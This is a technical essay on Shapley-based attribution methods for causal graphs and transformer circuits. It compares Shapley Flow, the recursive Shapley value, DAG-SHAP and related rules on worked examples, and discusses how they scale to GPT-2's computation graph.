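| Asymmetric | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shapley Flow was the only method with no error on either target, but the other methods give each feature a single number, which can't equal both effects when the two differ. The test also leaves out interactions, the hardest part of dividing credit. In a linear network, a path's effect doesn't depend on what arrives along other paths, so every order gives the same result and a single run of the search is enough. The zero errors confirm that the algorithm follows each route correctly, but they don't show whether averaging over depth-first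 orders is a good way to divide an interaction such as 2AB.

Another check used a chain of four identical features, X₁ to X₄, in which only X₄ feeds the model. The output changed by −1.82. Marginal values assigned the whole change to X₄, asymmetric values assigned it all to X₁, and conditional values assigned about −0.45 to each feature. Shapley Flow assigned −1.82 to every edge along the chain. Its result includes both the marginal and the asymmetric answers and shows how the signal passed through the chain.

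### Age and survival

The nonlinear examples have no known correct answer, but they show how far the rules can disagree. Wang and colleagues trained boosted decision trees to predict survival from the nutrition survey, which covers 9,932 people and 18 demographic and laboratory measurements. A higher output means a higher risk of death. In their main example, they compared a person aged 40 with one aged 35. They also explained two other predictions, and in all three the credit for age changed sign between methods.

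| Comparison | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40 with age 35 | 0.10 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| Age 42 with age 35 | 0.23 | −0.38 | 0.30 |
| Age 51 with 100 people averaging 50 | −0.07 | 0.23 | −0.08 |

In the main example, the conditional value makes being five years older look protective, although predicted risk generally rises with age. The paper traces this to orders in which other features join before age. The 40-year-old has a serum magnesium level typical of someone older, so once magnesium has joined, the expected age is above 40. Adding the true age lowers that expectation, and the predicted risk falls with it. The negative credit accurately reflects the information that age adds once the magnesium level is known, but it would mislead anyone who took it for the effect of getting older.

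The marginal and asymmetric values for age agree in sign but differ in size. Shapley Flow explains the difference by showing that age affects the prediction both directly and through blood pressure. For serum protein, the marginal value is −0.09 and the asymmetric value is 0. The edges show that serum protein passes on a signal from an earlier node for blood protein in general, and the asymmetric values credit only that earlier node.

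The asymmetric column needs some caution because Wang and colleagues had no public software for asymmetric values. They used the Shapley Flow credits of the noise nodes instead, which they consider equivalent. But noise nodes have no causes, so they can join in any order, while Frye and colleagues would place each feature after its known causes. The results can differ when features interact. Suppose B = A + N, where N is noise, and the model computes A × (B − A). Changing A and N from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. A gets 0 and B gets 1 if A must join before B, but A and N each get 1/2 if they can join in either order.

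Effects that cancel are a better argument for crediting edges. For one person in the income data, aged 30 and compared with someone aged 39, the three rules gave age credits of −0.02, −0.03 and 0.01, which all make age look unimportant. Shapley Flow showed that age raised the prediction along some edges and lowered it along others. Averaged over 1,000 people, the direct effects of age and sex were opposite in sign to their indirect effects, which a single score for each feature can't show.

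The reliability of these explanations is limited by that of the causal graphs they use. Wang and colleagues drew the nutrition graph from what they describe as their limited understanding of the subject. They call it an oversimplification, particularly in how it relates race to health measurements. They also estimated the credits from 10,000 sampled orderings, because an exact calculation would have required too much computation.

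### From features to network components

Later work still applies Shapley Flow to causal graphs of variables. *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* trains a boosted-tree model for every intermediate and target variable, with the variable's parents as inputs. The Python package shapflow, available on PyPI, implements Shapley Flow.

Wang and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of methods for a network's internal nodes, such as conductance and DeepLIFT, which they argue implicitly assume linearity and continuity. Shapley Flow only needs to evaluate each node's function, so it also works with discrete variables and with models that have no gradients. Their experiments do not credit the edges between a neural network's components.

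The mathematics doesn't require the nodes to be features, however, and the paper notes that the model in the slippery-pavement example could itself be expanded into a graph. As with causal Shapley values, a network is in some respects easier to handle, because its graph doesn't have to be estimated. A deterministic network also needs no noise nodes, so every change in it originates in the input. This weakens one objection by Sun and colleagues, that Shapley Flow ignores contributions originating at intermediate nodes.

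Boundary consistency guarantees that credit outside the model is the same however the model computes its output, but it doesn't guarantee this for edges inside the model. This limit matters more for neural networks than for causal graphs. Suppose a network computed the four-node function by sending x directly to one node that outputs 4x². Its outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 would match those of the four-node network, but there would be no edge A→B to credit. Credit on internal edges therefore describes one implementation, as a circuit does.

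*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* describes Shapley Flow as "a quite complex concept" because its definition depends on handling paths one at a time in depth-first order. This search is easy for the two paths of the four-node network, but a transformer has too many paths for an exact search to be practical.

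## Other rules for dividing credit among edges

Judea Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects (2001) are a simpler way to separate two routes. They need only a few evaluations of the model and no search through its paths. But when the routes interact, the two effects may not add up to the total effect. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) gives an example in which X₂ = X₁ and Y = X₁X₂, so X₁ affects Y both directly and through X₂. Changing X₁ from 0 to 1 changes Y from 0 to 1, but the natural direct and indirect effects are both 0.

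The natural direct effect is the change in Y when X₁ takes its new value and X₂ keeps its old one. Here that is 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. The natural indirect effect is the change in Y when X₂ responds to the new X₁ but the direct route still carries the old value. Here that is 0 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 0. Both effects are 0, although the total effect is 1. Pearl called the relationship between the three quantities "strange".

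In the four-node network, the two routes from A to Y each have a natural effect of 1, because either one raises Y from 0 to 1 if the other still delivers 0. These effects add up to 2, but Y changes by 4. The remaining 2 comes from the term 2AB, which contributes only when both routes deliver their new values.

### Path-specific effects

Pearl extended the idea to graphs with any number of paths. To find the effect of one path, we let its edges carry new values while every other edge carries its old value, and we compare the output with the baseline. In a linear model, these path-specific effects add up to the total change in the output, because the effect of each path doesn't depend on what arrives along the others. Singal and Michailidis use the example X₂ = 2X₁, X₃ = 3X₁ and Y = 5X₁ + X₂ + X₃. When X₁ goes from 0 to 1, Y rises by 10, of which 5 comes along the direct path, 2 through X₂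 and 3 through X₃.

With interactions, the sum can be too small, as above, or too large. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. Each path has an effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2, although only one bottle shatters. Singal and Michailidis found a smaller excess in a simulated model of income, where they changed race and sex together. The probability of a high income rose by 0.43, but the path-specific effects added up to 0.54.

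We can make the routes' effects add up to the total effect by switching the routes on one at a time and measuring the second route's effect with the first already on. But for Y = X₁X₂, this gives the whole effect to whichever route comes second. Singal and Michailidis average over the two orders, which gives each route 1/2. In the four-node network, the same average gives each route (1 + 3)/2 = 2. For two routes, this is the Shapley value with routes as players. Larger graphs are harder because routes share edges, so we have to decide which combinations of edges to average over.

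### The recursive Shapley value

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, proposed dividing credit separately at each node. Their recursive Shapley value starts at the top of the graph by dividing the change in output among the sources. It then works down, dividing each node's credit among its outgoing edges. Below the sources, a node's credit is the total credit on its incoming edges.

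The calculation starts by adding an extra node that feeds all the sources. The players at this node are its outgoing edges, and a coalition's value is the network's output when only the sources in the coalition have changed. At any other node j, the players are again the outgoing edges, but a coalition E has the value

vⱼ(E) = the credit j would receive from upstream if only the edges in E passed on its new value

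The Shapley value of this game gives the credit on each of j's edges. The method is recursive because computing vⱼ(E) requires repeating the upstream calculations with some of j's edges switched off.

In the linear example, X₁ is the only source and gets a credit of 10. Switching off its edge to X₂ would reduce that credit by 2 whether the other edges are on or off, so that edge gets 2. The direct edge gets 5 and the edge to X₃ gets 3, matching the path-specific effects.

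In the four-node network, x→A gets 4. At A, the value of a coalition is 0 with neither outgoing edge on, 1 with only one on, and 4 with both on. Each outgoing edge therefore gets 2, and the 2 credited to A→B is passed on to B→Y. Shapley Flow gives the same credits.

On a tree, the recursion is the two-step calculation of the Owen value. The recursive Shapley value extends this calculation to graphs whose branches meet again.

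Four axioms uniquely determine the method. Flow conservation means the same as under Shapley Flow, and the credit leaving the added node must equal the change in output. Flow symmetry gives equal credit to two edges leaving the same node if they make the same difference in that node's game. Flow nullity gives zero credit to an edge that makes no difference in that game, and flow linearity means the same as linearity in Shapley's list.

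The proof applies Shapley's theorem at one node after another. If all of a node's outgoing edges are off, its new value doesn't reach any other node, so it would receive no credit from upstream. The edges therefore divide the node's entire credit, and conservation takes the place of the efficiency axiom. But this uniqueness depends on the games vⱼ, whose definition already includes the top-down recursion. Someone who doubts that each node should divide what it received from above can reject the games while accepting all of Shapley's axioms.

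### Credit for a route that was blocked

Singal and Michailidis use the bottle example again to show that the sources' credits don't depend on how much detail the graph contains. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first, so that Billy's rock hits the bottle only if Suzy's misses. A more detailed graph has a node for each hit, with an edge from Suzy's hit to Billy's because her hit prevents his. Suzy and Billy get 1/2 each in both the simple graph and the detailed one. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's alternative measure, degree of responsibility, also gives them 1/2 each in the simple graph but lowers Billy's share to 0 in the detailed one.

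Working through the recursion in the detailed graph gives the following credits to the edges around the two hits.

| Edge | Credit |
|---|---|
| Suzy's throw → Suzy's hit | 1/2 |
| Suzy's hit → bottle | 3/4 |
| Suzy's hit → Billy's hit | −1/4 |
| Billy's throw → Billy's hit | 1/2 |
| Billy's hit → bottle | 1/4 |

The edge in the last row gets credit even though it delivers 0 on both inputs, since Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle when nobody throws or when both he and Suzy throw. The credit comes from coalitions that include Billy's throw without Suzy's, where his rock does hit. Shapley Flow gives the same five numbers. The edge is an exception to the rule of thumb that credit only goes to parts that behave differently on the two inputs. A backup component that is inactive on both inputs can get credit for what it would do if something else failed.

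### Where it departs from Shapley Flow

The two flow methods agree on the four-node network and on trees, but not on every graph. They can differ when several signals combine at a node and then separate again. Suppose

M = X₁ + X₂,  P = M,  Y = M²P

where X₁ and X₂ both go from 0 to 1. M goes from 0 to 2, and Y goes from 0 to 8. M has two outgoing edges, one directly to Y and one to P.

The recursive Shapley value gives 4 to each source, so M has 8 to pass on. If only one of M's two outgoing edges is on, one of the two factors is 0, so Y stays at 0. By flow symmetry, the edges get 4 each.

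Under Shapley Flow, the depth-first search reaches M twice, once from each source. The first visit raises M to 1 and the second raises it to 2. On each visit, the search can follow either outgoing edge first.

| Visit to M | Edge that goes first | Change in Y from M→Y | Change in Y from M→P |
|---|---|---|---|
| M rises to 1 | M→Y | 0 | 1 |
| M rises to 1 | M→P | 1 | 0 |
| M rises to 2 | M→Y | 3 | 4 |
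| M rises to 2 | M→P | 6 | 1 |

Averaging over the order on each visit and adding the two visits gives 5 to M→Y and 3 to M→P.

The results differ because an edge in Shapley Flow keeps the last value it delivered until its next update. During the second visit, Y can have M = 2 from the direct edge while P still has M = 1. This never happens in the recursive method, where an edge delivers either its sender's current value or its corrupted one, so two active edges from the same node always deliver the same value.

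Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only solution to their axioms, and Singal and Michailidis prove that the recursive value is the only solution to theirs. The results don't conflict because the two sets of axioms differ. Shapley Flow violates flow symmetry in this graph, and the recursive value doesn't use the equally weighted histories that Wang and colleagues build into their efficiency axiom.

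There is a case for each answer. M enters Y squared along the direct edge but only to the first power through P, and Shapley Flow's 5 and 3 reflect that difference because the method evaluates Y at an intermediate value of M. But if we replaced X₁ and X₂ with a single source that went from 0 to 2, M would change in one step, and Shapley Flow would also give 4 and 4. Its credits for M's outgoing edges therefore depend on how we divide the input, even when nothing downstream of M changes. In this graph, the recursive value gives 4 and 4 with either one source or two.

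### Estimating the recursive value

In a linear model, computing the recursive Shapley value for all edges takes time proportional to the size of the graph. In general, the recursion can require on the order of 2^(n²) evaluations for n nodes. Singal and Michailidis found no tractable formula even for linear models that also include products of pairs of variables, so they rewrote the recursion as a sum over paths, which makes sampling possible.

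To find the credit on an edge, take every path from the added node that ends with that edge. Call the other edges leaving the nodes on the path its sister edges. For a path with k edges and a set S of active sister edges, compute

Σ (−1)ᵏ⁻|ⱽ| × y(V ∪ S)

where V runs over all subsets of the path's edges, and y is the output when the edges in V and S are on, together with all edges that leave nodes off the path. The alternating signs isolate the part of the output that needs every edge on the path. Average this quantity over the sets S, with Shapley weights at each node, and add up the averages for all the paths.

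In the four-node network, B→Y has one path, and that path's only sister edge is A→Y. The path adds 1 when A→Y is off and 3 when A→Y is on, because it then raises the output from 1 to 4. The average is 2, as before.

The sampling method draws S at random for each path. At each node, it first picks how many sister edges to switch on, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. The estimate is correct on average, and with n samples its variance falls in proportion to 1/n. The probability of an error larger than any fixed size falls exponentially as n grows.

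Singal and Michailidis tested this on layered graphs in which every node multiplies all the nodes in the layer before it, so that the exact credits follow from symmetry. With three layers of three nodes, the variance for an edge with credit 1/3 fell from 0.0037 with 100 samples to 0.0003 with 900. With three layers of seven nodes, 900 samples took about 90 seconds. With five layers of seven, the same number took about seven hours, because the method still goes through every path and every subset of each path's edges. Singal and Michailidis suggest sampling the paths and subsets too, but they didn't do this in the timed runs.

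### DAG-SHAP

Sun and colleagues object to both flow methods and propose a third rule for edges, DAG-SHAP. Its basic operation is an edge intervention, which sets the value that one node sends to one receiver to what it would be for the input being explained. The receiver then recomputes its value and passes the result on. The sender's other edges are unaffected.

DAG-SHAP switches edges on one at a time in topological order, so every edge into a node comes before any edge out of it. An edge's credit is its marginal contribution averaged over all such orders, with equal weight on each. A feature's credit is the sum over its outgoing edges. Because all the edges are players in a single game, the credits of all edges together add up to the change in output, whereas under Shapley Flow the credits of the edges in each cut add up to it.

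Sun and colleagues want a feature's credit to meet four conditions:

- **Causality:** credit reflects the effects of interventions and not correlations.
- **Efficiency:** the credits of all features add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline.
- **Externality:** a feature can benefit from cooperating with its descendants, so the calculation has to include coalitions that contain them.
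- **Exogeneity:** a feature gets credit only for its own influence, and not for what it inherited from its causes.

Asymmetric values fail the externality condition because a cause always joins before its effects. DAG-SHAP avoids this by splitting the cause into edges. For example, in the order A→B, B→Y, A→Y, A's direct edge to Y joins after B's edge to Y.

Sun and colleagues judge that Shapley Flow fails efficiency and exogeneity, and that the recursive Shapley value fails both of these and externality. The externality verdict seems to conflict with the four-node network, where the recursive value averages A→Y's contributions with A→B off and on. This gives the same credits as Shapley Flow, which passes the externality test.

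The criticism about exogeneity is more serious. If X₂ = X₁ + noise, part of the change in X₂ may come from the noise rather than X₁. Shapley Flow and the recursive value let credit enter only at the sources, so they cannot credit the noise unless the graph includes an extra source for it.

### A worked example with a changing baseline

In one of the paper's examples with this structure, X₁ and the noise are both uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is their sum, and Y = max(X₁, X₂). The input to explain is X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. Sun and colleagues report that DAG-SHAP credits X₁ with 3/2 and X₂ with 1/2, and argue that X₁ should get more because it also acts through X₂.

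The baseline output should be 1, not the 0 used in the calculation, because X₂ is never smaller than X₁, so Y always equals X₂, which averages 1 under the stated distributions. The expected output when only the edge X₁→Y is on should be 7/6, not 5/4, because Y is then the larger of 1 and the sum of two uniform numbers. Correcting both numbers makes the two features equal.

| Starting values | Baseline output | Credit to X₁ | Credit to X₂ |
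|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁ and noise both uniform | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁ = 0, noise uniform | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| X₁ = 0, noise = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

X₁ gets more credit than X₂ only if it starts at exactly 0 while the noise stays random. The contrast with causal Shapley values still holds after the correction. With both variables uniform, causal Shapley values give 1/4 to X₁ and 3/4 to X₂, because setting X₂ directly also credits it with the influence it would normally inherit from X₁. So the example supports DAG-SHAP's way of separating inherited influence, but it doesn't show that X₁ matters more.

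The paper's experiments are also weaker evidence than they first appear to be. In one experiment, two source features affect two other features, and all four affect the target. Sun and colleagues made a benchmark by splitting each source into three copies, one for each outgoing edge, and computing asymmetric causal values for the copies. DAG-SHAP had a mean absolute error of 6.84 against this benchmark, compared with 19.80 for marginal values, 58.75 for causal values and 78.92 for asymmetric values on the unsplit graph.

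But once every node has a single outgoing edge, a topological order of the nodes is also a topological order of the edges, so the benchmark is DAG-SHAP's own calculation in another form. The close match confirms that the software works, but not that this is the right way to divide credit. Sun and colleagues left Shapley Flow and the recursive value out of the comparison because, they said, every feature in their data has a contribution of its own.

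### What a node adds itself

The flow methods could have been included if the graph had contained noise nodes like those in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* points out that flow conservation has a natural interpretation when noise nodes are present, in which the credit leaving a feature Xⱼ equals the credit it inherits from its causes plus the credit of its own noise Nⱼ. Using noise nodes requires knowing how each feature depends on its causes and its noise, whereas DAG-SHAP needs only the graph and the data distribution.

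The same paper proposes a measure of what a node adds itself. If a late train A delays train B, which delays train C, the intrinsic contribution of B is only the delay that B adds to what it inherited from A. To calculate it, we write the target Xₙ as a function of all the noise terms and measure how much learning one of them reduces the uncertainty about Xₙ:

ICC(Xⱼ given T) = ψ(Xₙ | N_T) − ψ(Xₙ | Nⱼ, N_T)

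Here ICC is the intrinsic causal contribution, ψ is a measure of uncertainty such as variance, and N_T is a set of noise terms we already know. Because ICC depends on T, the method uses the Shapley value, with the noise terms as players.

A node that only copies its parent has no noise, so its intrinsic contribution is zero. Causal Shapley values can give such a node credit, as they did when B received 0.5 in the four-node network, and the paper considers this a flaw in using them to measure intrinsic contribution.

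The paper distinguishes intrinsic contribution from the effect of an intervention. If three authors take turns writing one section each of a document, the last author could also have changed the first two sections. Blaming that author for an error in the first section makes sense if we care about what they could have changed rather than what they wrote.

### The objection inside a neural network

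For real-world features, the objection to flow methods is fair unless the graph includes noise nodes. A person's education, for example, depends on their background but also on many other things. But in a network with fixed weights, every change starts at the input, so intermediate components add no variation of their own.

DAG-SHAP's result for the four-node network shows what follows. If we start the graph at A, there are three valid orders.

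| Order | A→B | A→Y | B→Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B, A→Y, B→Y | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A→B, B→Y, A→Y | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A→Y, A→B, B→Y | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 5/3 | 7/3 | 0 |

B→Y gets no credit because B changes as soon as A→B carries its new value. B→Y is then already carrying a 1 when it is updated, so fixing it at 1 makes no difference. Yet B→Y is essential to the computation, since ablating it lowers Y from 4 to 1. If the graph starts at x, the edge x→A always comes first and gets all the credit, 4, while every edge inside the network gets zero.

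The unequal split between A→B and A→Y has no basis in the computation either. It arises because B→Y has to follow A→B, which puts A→B ahead of A→Y in two of the three orders. If the route through B had m edges, each passing on an exact copy, A→Y would get (1 + 3m)/(m + 1), which is 7/3 for m = 2 and approaches 3 as the chain gets longer, although the added nodes do nothing. Shapley Flow's boundary consistency rules out this dependence, and under Shapley Flow A→Y gets 2 however long the chain is.

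Intrinsic causal contribution gives B zero for the same reason. If A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 4, so its variance is 4. A accounts for all of this variance because A determines Y. If the graph starts at x, A is also a copy, and x accounts for all the variance.

Either rule, applied to a transformer, would therefore trace the entire change back to the input. This correctly identifies where the change originated, but it doesn't distinguish a head that passes the change on from one that ignores it. Researchers looking for a circuit want to know which components the change passes through, and a measure that removes everything a component inherited removes that information. The flow methods measure how much of the change passes through each component. Giving B a noise node would not change their results, since its noise would have the same value in both runs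 and get zero credit.

This reply assumes that the graph contains everything that changes between the two runs. If a researcher leaves some components out of the graph, or adds a steering vector to B's output on the clean run only, part of the change enters partway through the network. Sun and colleagues' objection then applies, and the researcher needs to add a source for that part.

### Every rule on the same network

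The table shows the results for the four-node network. A dash means the rule doesn't assign that credit directly. Where a rule credits paths, an edge's entry is the sum of the credits of the paths that contain it.

| Rule | A | B | x→A | A→B | A→Y | B→Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley or Owen value (frozen) | 2 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Neuron Shapley, with corrupted values | 2.5 | 1.5 | – | – | – | – |
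| Conditional Shapley value | 2 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Causal Shapley value (recomputed) | 3.5 | 0.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Asymmetric, A first, frozen | 1 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| Asymmetric, A first, recomputed or conditional | 4 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Asymmetric, B first, frozen or recomputed | 3 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Asymmetric, B first, conditional | 0 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
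| Causal integrated gradients | 4 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Intrinsic causal contribution, graph starting at A | 4 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Path-specific effects | – | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley Flow | – | – | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recursive Shapley value | – | – | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DAG-SHAP, graph starting at A | 4 | 0 | – | 5/3 | 7/3 | 0 |
| DAG-SHAP, graph starting at x | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

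## Applying these rules to a transformer's computation graph

The four-node network has two paths from input to output, and GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷. We can still compute some of the rules exactly on a graph that large, but those rules give little or no credit to the connections between components. The flow methods credit these connections, but they need shortcuts that each leave something out.

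### Direct edges from a running total

The code that runs a transformer has no separate channel from each component to every later one, only the shared residual stream. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, obtain direct edges by writing the stream out as a sum. If y₀ is the embedded text and yⱼ is the output of the j-th attention or MLP layer, then

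yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

and each term in the sum becomes an edge into layer i. The same expansion works for single heads, except that heads in the same layer don't feed each other.

Ablating the edge from j to i means replacing yⱼ with its corrupted value only in the sum that forms i's input. Every other component still needs the current yⱼ, so the components can no longer share one residual stream. The implementation by Bhaskar and colleagues keeps a list of all earlier outputs and forms a separate sum for each component, which takes more memory than an ordinary run.

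Other graphs would describe the same computation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a graph's connections must be faithful to what the model computes, but that this requirement alone doesn't determine them. We could, for instance, draw the running total as a chain of nodes. GPT-2 small would then need only about 600 edges, but an edge into a head would carry everything that earlier components had written, so its credit wouldn't show which component the signal came from.

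Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 direct edges of this kind in GPT-2 small. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and Bhaskar and colleagues report 3.88 million for CodeLlama-13B.

Splitting the graph by token position makes it even larger. Haklay and colleagues give each attention head a copy at every position. They connect each copy to itself and to the head's copies at earlier positions, with one query, one key and one value edge per pair. A ten-token prompt has 55 such pairs per head, so GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, would have 23,760 of these attention edges in addition to ten copies of the ordinary graph.

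How effects are combined across positions affects which edges look important. Haklay and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They ranked the edges twice, once letting opposite effects at different positions cancel and once adding up absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data.

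### One search, 10¹⁷ paths

In each layer, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP block or skip it. Each layer therefore has 13 × 2 = 26 routes, and the 12 layers together have 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, paths. If we count a head's three inputs separately, each layer has 37 × 2 = 74 routes, and the total is about 2.7 × 10²². Counting paths through different token positions separately would multiply the total further.

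One depth-first ordering in Shapley Flow visits every path. At a million paths per second, a single ordering would take about 3,000 years even with the smaller count, and Wang and colleagues averaged over 10,000 orderings in their experiments. They list complex graphs as a topic for future work. Singal and Michailidis's sampling method for the recursive Shapley value also goes through every path. For each of the longest paths, which have 25 edges, it sums 2²⁵ terms, or about 34 million.

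DAG-SHAP takes much less compute because it needs no list of paths. Sun and colleagues draw a random topological order of the edges, fix the first few at their clean values, and compute the rest of the network forward from there. But the method gives zero credit to every edge that leaves a head or MLP block, for the same reason as B→Y in the four-node network. It credits the entire change to the 445 edges that leave the input (432 into heads, 12 into MLP blocks and one into the output), so the credits show where the change enters the network but not where it goes next.

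### Asymmetric values one block at a time

In this graph, the 12 heads of a layer form one block and each MLP forms another. Every component feeds all later blocks, so a causes-first (topological) order must include all of one block before any of the next. Only the order of the heads within a layer can vary.

A coalition therefore consists of all the earlier blocks plus some of the heads in the current layer. That leaves 12 × 2¹² + 1 = 49,153 coalitions, compared with 2¹⁵⁶ when any order is allowed. The earlier ten-head experiment evaluated 1,024 coalitions in 21 minutes. At that speed, an exact calculation for all of GPT-2 small would take about 17 hours.

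These rules take little compute, but their results are of limited use. If the input is a player and the components are recomputed, the input joins first, every component responds, and the output immediately reaches its clean value, so the input gets all the credit. Holding the input at its corrupted value and leaving it out of the game has a limited effect. Once all earlier blocks are clean, a later component differs from its clean value only because it also reads the embedded text directly, which is still corrupted, so it gets credit only for that difference.

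With frozen components, each block is credited given all the earlier ones. But the calculation sets every component's output directly, so only the output node still computes anything: it adds up what it receives, normalises the sum and converts it into token scores. If the quantity to explain is the difference between two token scores, then apart from the normalisation it is a weighted sum of the components' outputs, and a component adds the same amount no matter when it joins. The asymmetric, ordinary and Owen values then all equal the component's direct contribution to that difference, so a head that affects the output only by changing where a later head attends gets no credit.

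### Normalisation makes edges interact

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation to the input of every attention layer and MLP block, and again before the output. It rescales a vector x as

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and γ and β are learned constants. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that everything here except the division by σ can be absorbed into neighbouring weights. σ depends on the whole sum, so each edge into a component changes how strongly the component receives all the others.

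A small example shows how this affects credit. Suppose a component receives a vector with three entries, divides it by its length and reads only the first entry. The third entry is always 4. One edge raises the first entry from 0 to 3, and another raises the second entry from 0 to 12.

| Edges on | Vector | Length | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| first | (3, 0, 4) | 5 | 3/5 |
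| second | (0, 12, 4) | 12.6 | 0 |
| both | (3, 12, 4) | 13 | 3/13 |

Averaged over the two orders, the first edge gets a credit of about 0.42 and the second gets about −0.18, even though the second writes only to an entry that the component never reads. In a real transformer, almost any edge that carries a different value on the two inputs has some effect of this kind. The null player and dummy edge axioms therefore seldom give an edge exactly zero credit, and a long list of tiny credits may reflect only rescaling.

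Researchers usually avoid the problem by holding σ at its value from the original run. Baroni and colleagues measured how much this distorts the direct effects of GPT-2 small's heads on the score of the correct next token. Across 1,000 text sequences, the values computed with σ fixed were off by 49% of the average size of the true effects. They measured effects by removing a head's output. Replacing it with its value from a similar, corrupted prompt would probably change σ less, so the error may be smaller in that case.

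Baroni and colleagues also removed the problem by replacing σ with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, while training the model a little further. This made the direct effects exact, and the order of the components would no longer matter in the frozen calculation above. The model performed slightly worse without normalisation. GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. But the result is a new model, and they advise caution in using it as a stand-in for the original. Removing normalisation also didn't significantly improve attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effects of ablations from gradients. The new model still has the nonlinearities in attention and the MLP blocks.

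### Splitting and merging components

Shapley Flow's boundary consistency keeps the credit of upstream edges unchanged when someone draws the downstream part of a network in more detail. But splitting or merging upstream components can change the credit of downstream edges, and of other components alongside the ones that were split or merged.

Suppose two heads each add 1 to the input of a component that outputs the cube of what it receives. The output rises from 0 to 8, and each head gets a credit of 4. If we draw one head as two halves that add 1/2 each, the other head raises the output by 1 if it joins first, by 1.5³ − 0.5³ = 3.25 if it joins between the halves, and by 7 if it joins last. Its credit is the average of these, so it falls from 4 to 3.75 even though neither the head nor the overall computation has changed.

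If the two halves share a parent node that feeds only them, depth-first search visits them one right after the other, and the other head again gets a credit of 4. The result depends on the grouping, as it did for the three heads in the section on Owen values. Heads in the same layer of a transformer have no such parent node, because every upstream node feeds all of them.

Researchers can draw a transformer's computation graph at many levels of detail. An MLP block in GPT-2 small can be a single node or 3,072 separate neurons, and Conmy and colleagues describe graphs whose nodes range from whole blocks to single neurons and token positions. In the workflow they observed, researchers repeat their experiments with a different dataset or level of detail until they are satisfied with the explanation. This is reasonable for exploring a network, but it makes a credit of, say, 0.3 hard to interpret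 unless we also know how the researcher drew the graph and when they settled on it.

### Coarser graphs, pruned graphs and sampled paths

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to merge components. If each layer of GPT-2 small is a single node, the graph has 91 edges and 4,096 paths, so thousands of depth-first orderings are practical. If attention and MLP blocks stay separate, there are 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, and a single ordering is still possible. Both graphs show how credit passes between layers, but neither separates the individual attention heads, which are the focus of most accounts of circuits.

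Saurez and colleagues look at one attention head at a time instead. They already have a score for each edge into the head's query, key and value inputs. To weight the three sets of scores, they treat the inputs as players in a game, which takes eight evaluations. The game doesn't divide credit among the earlier components that feed each input. That division still depends on the original edge scores.

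Positions can also be merged. Haklay and colleagues group tokens into spans with a shared role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. This makes sentences of different lengths comparable, but opposite effects within a span can still cancel.

Another option is to prune the graph first and divide credit only among the edges that remain. Conmy and colleagues kept only 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges for a task in which the model must complete a second year so that it is later than the first. Bhaskar and colleagues train a number between 0 and 1 for every edge, which sets the mix of its clean and corrupted values, and push most of these numbers to 0. On a task with true-or-false expressions, they matched the full CodeLlama-13B model with about 0.04% of its edges.

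Less templated prompts are harder. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Wu and Barez found that ranking edges by their estimated individual effects needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the graph, to beat choosing edges at random. Sampling several candidate circuits and keeping the best one worked much better, recovering about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question with 1.3% of the edges. Credit computed on such a subgraph would leave the other 40% unassigned, because the credits add up to the change in the subgraph's output.

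Pruning can also determine how credit is divided before any Shapley calculation starts. Two edges in an either-or arrangement should get one half each. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues tests edges one at a time and permanently prunes any whose removal makes little difference. It would prune whichever of the two it tested first and then have to keep the other, which would get all the credit in the pruned graph. They report one case in which the testing order affected their results. Methods that choose all the edges jointly don't depend on the order, but a penalty on the number of edges still favours keeping only one of the two.

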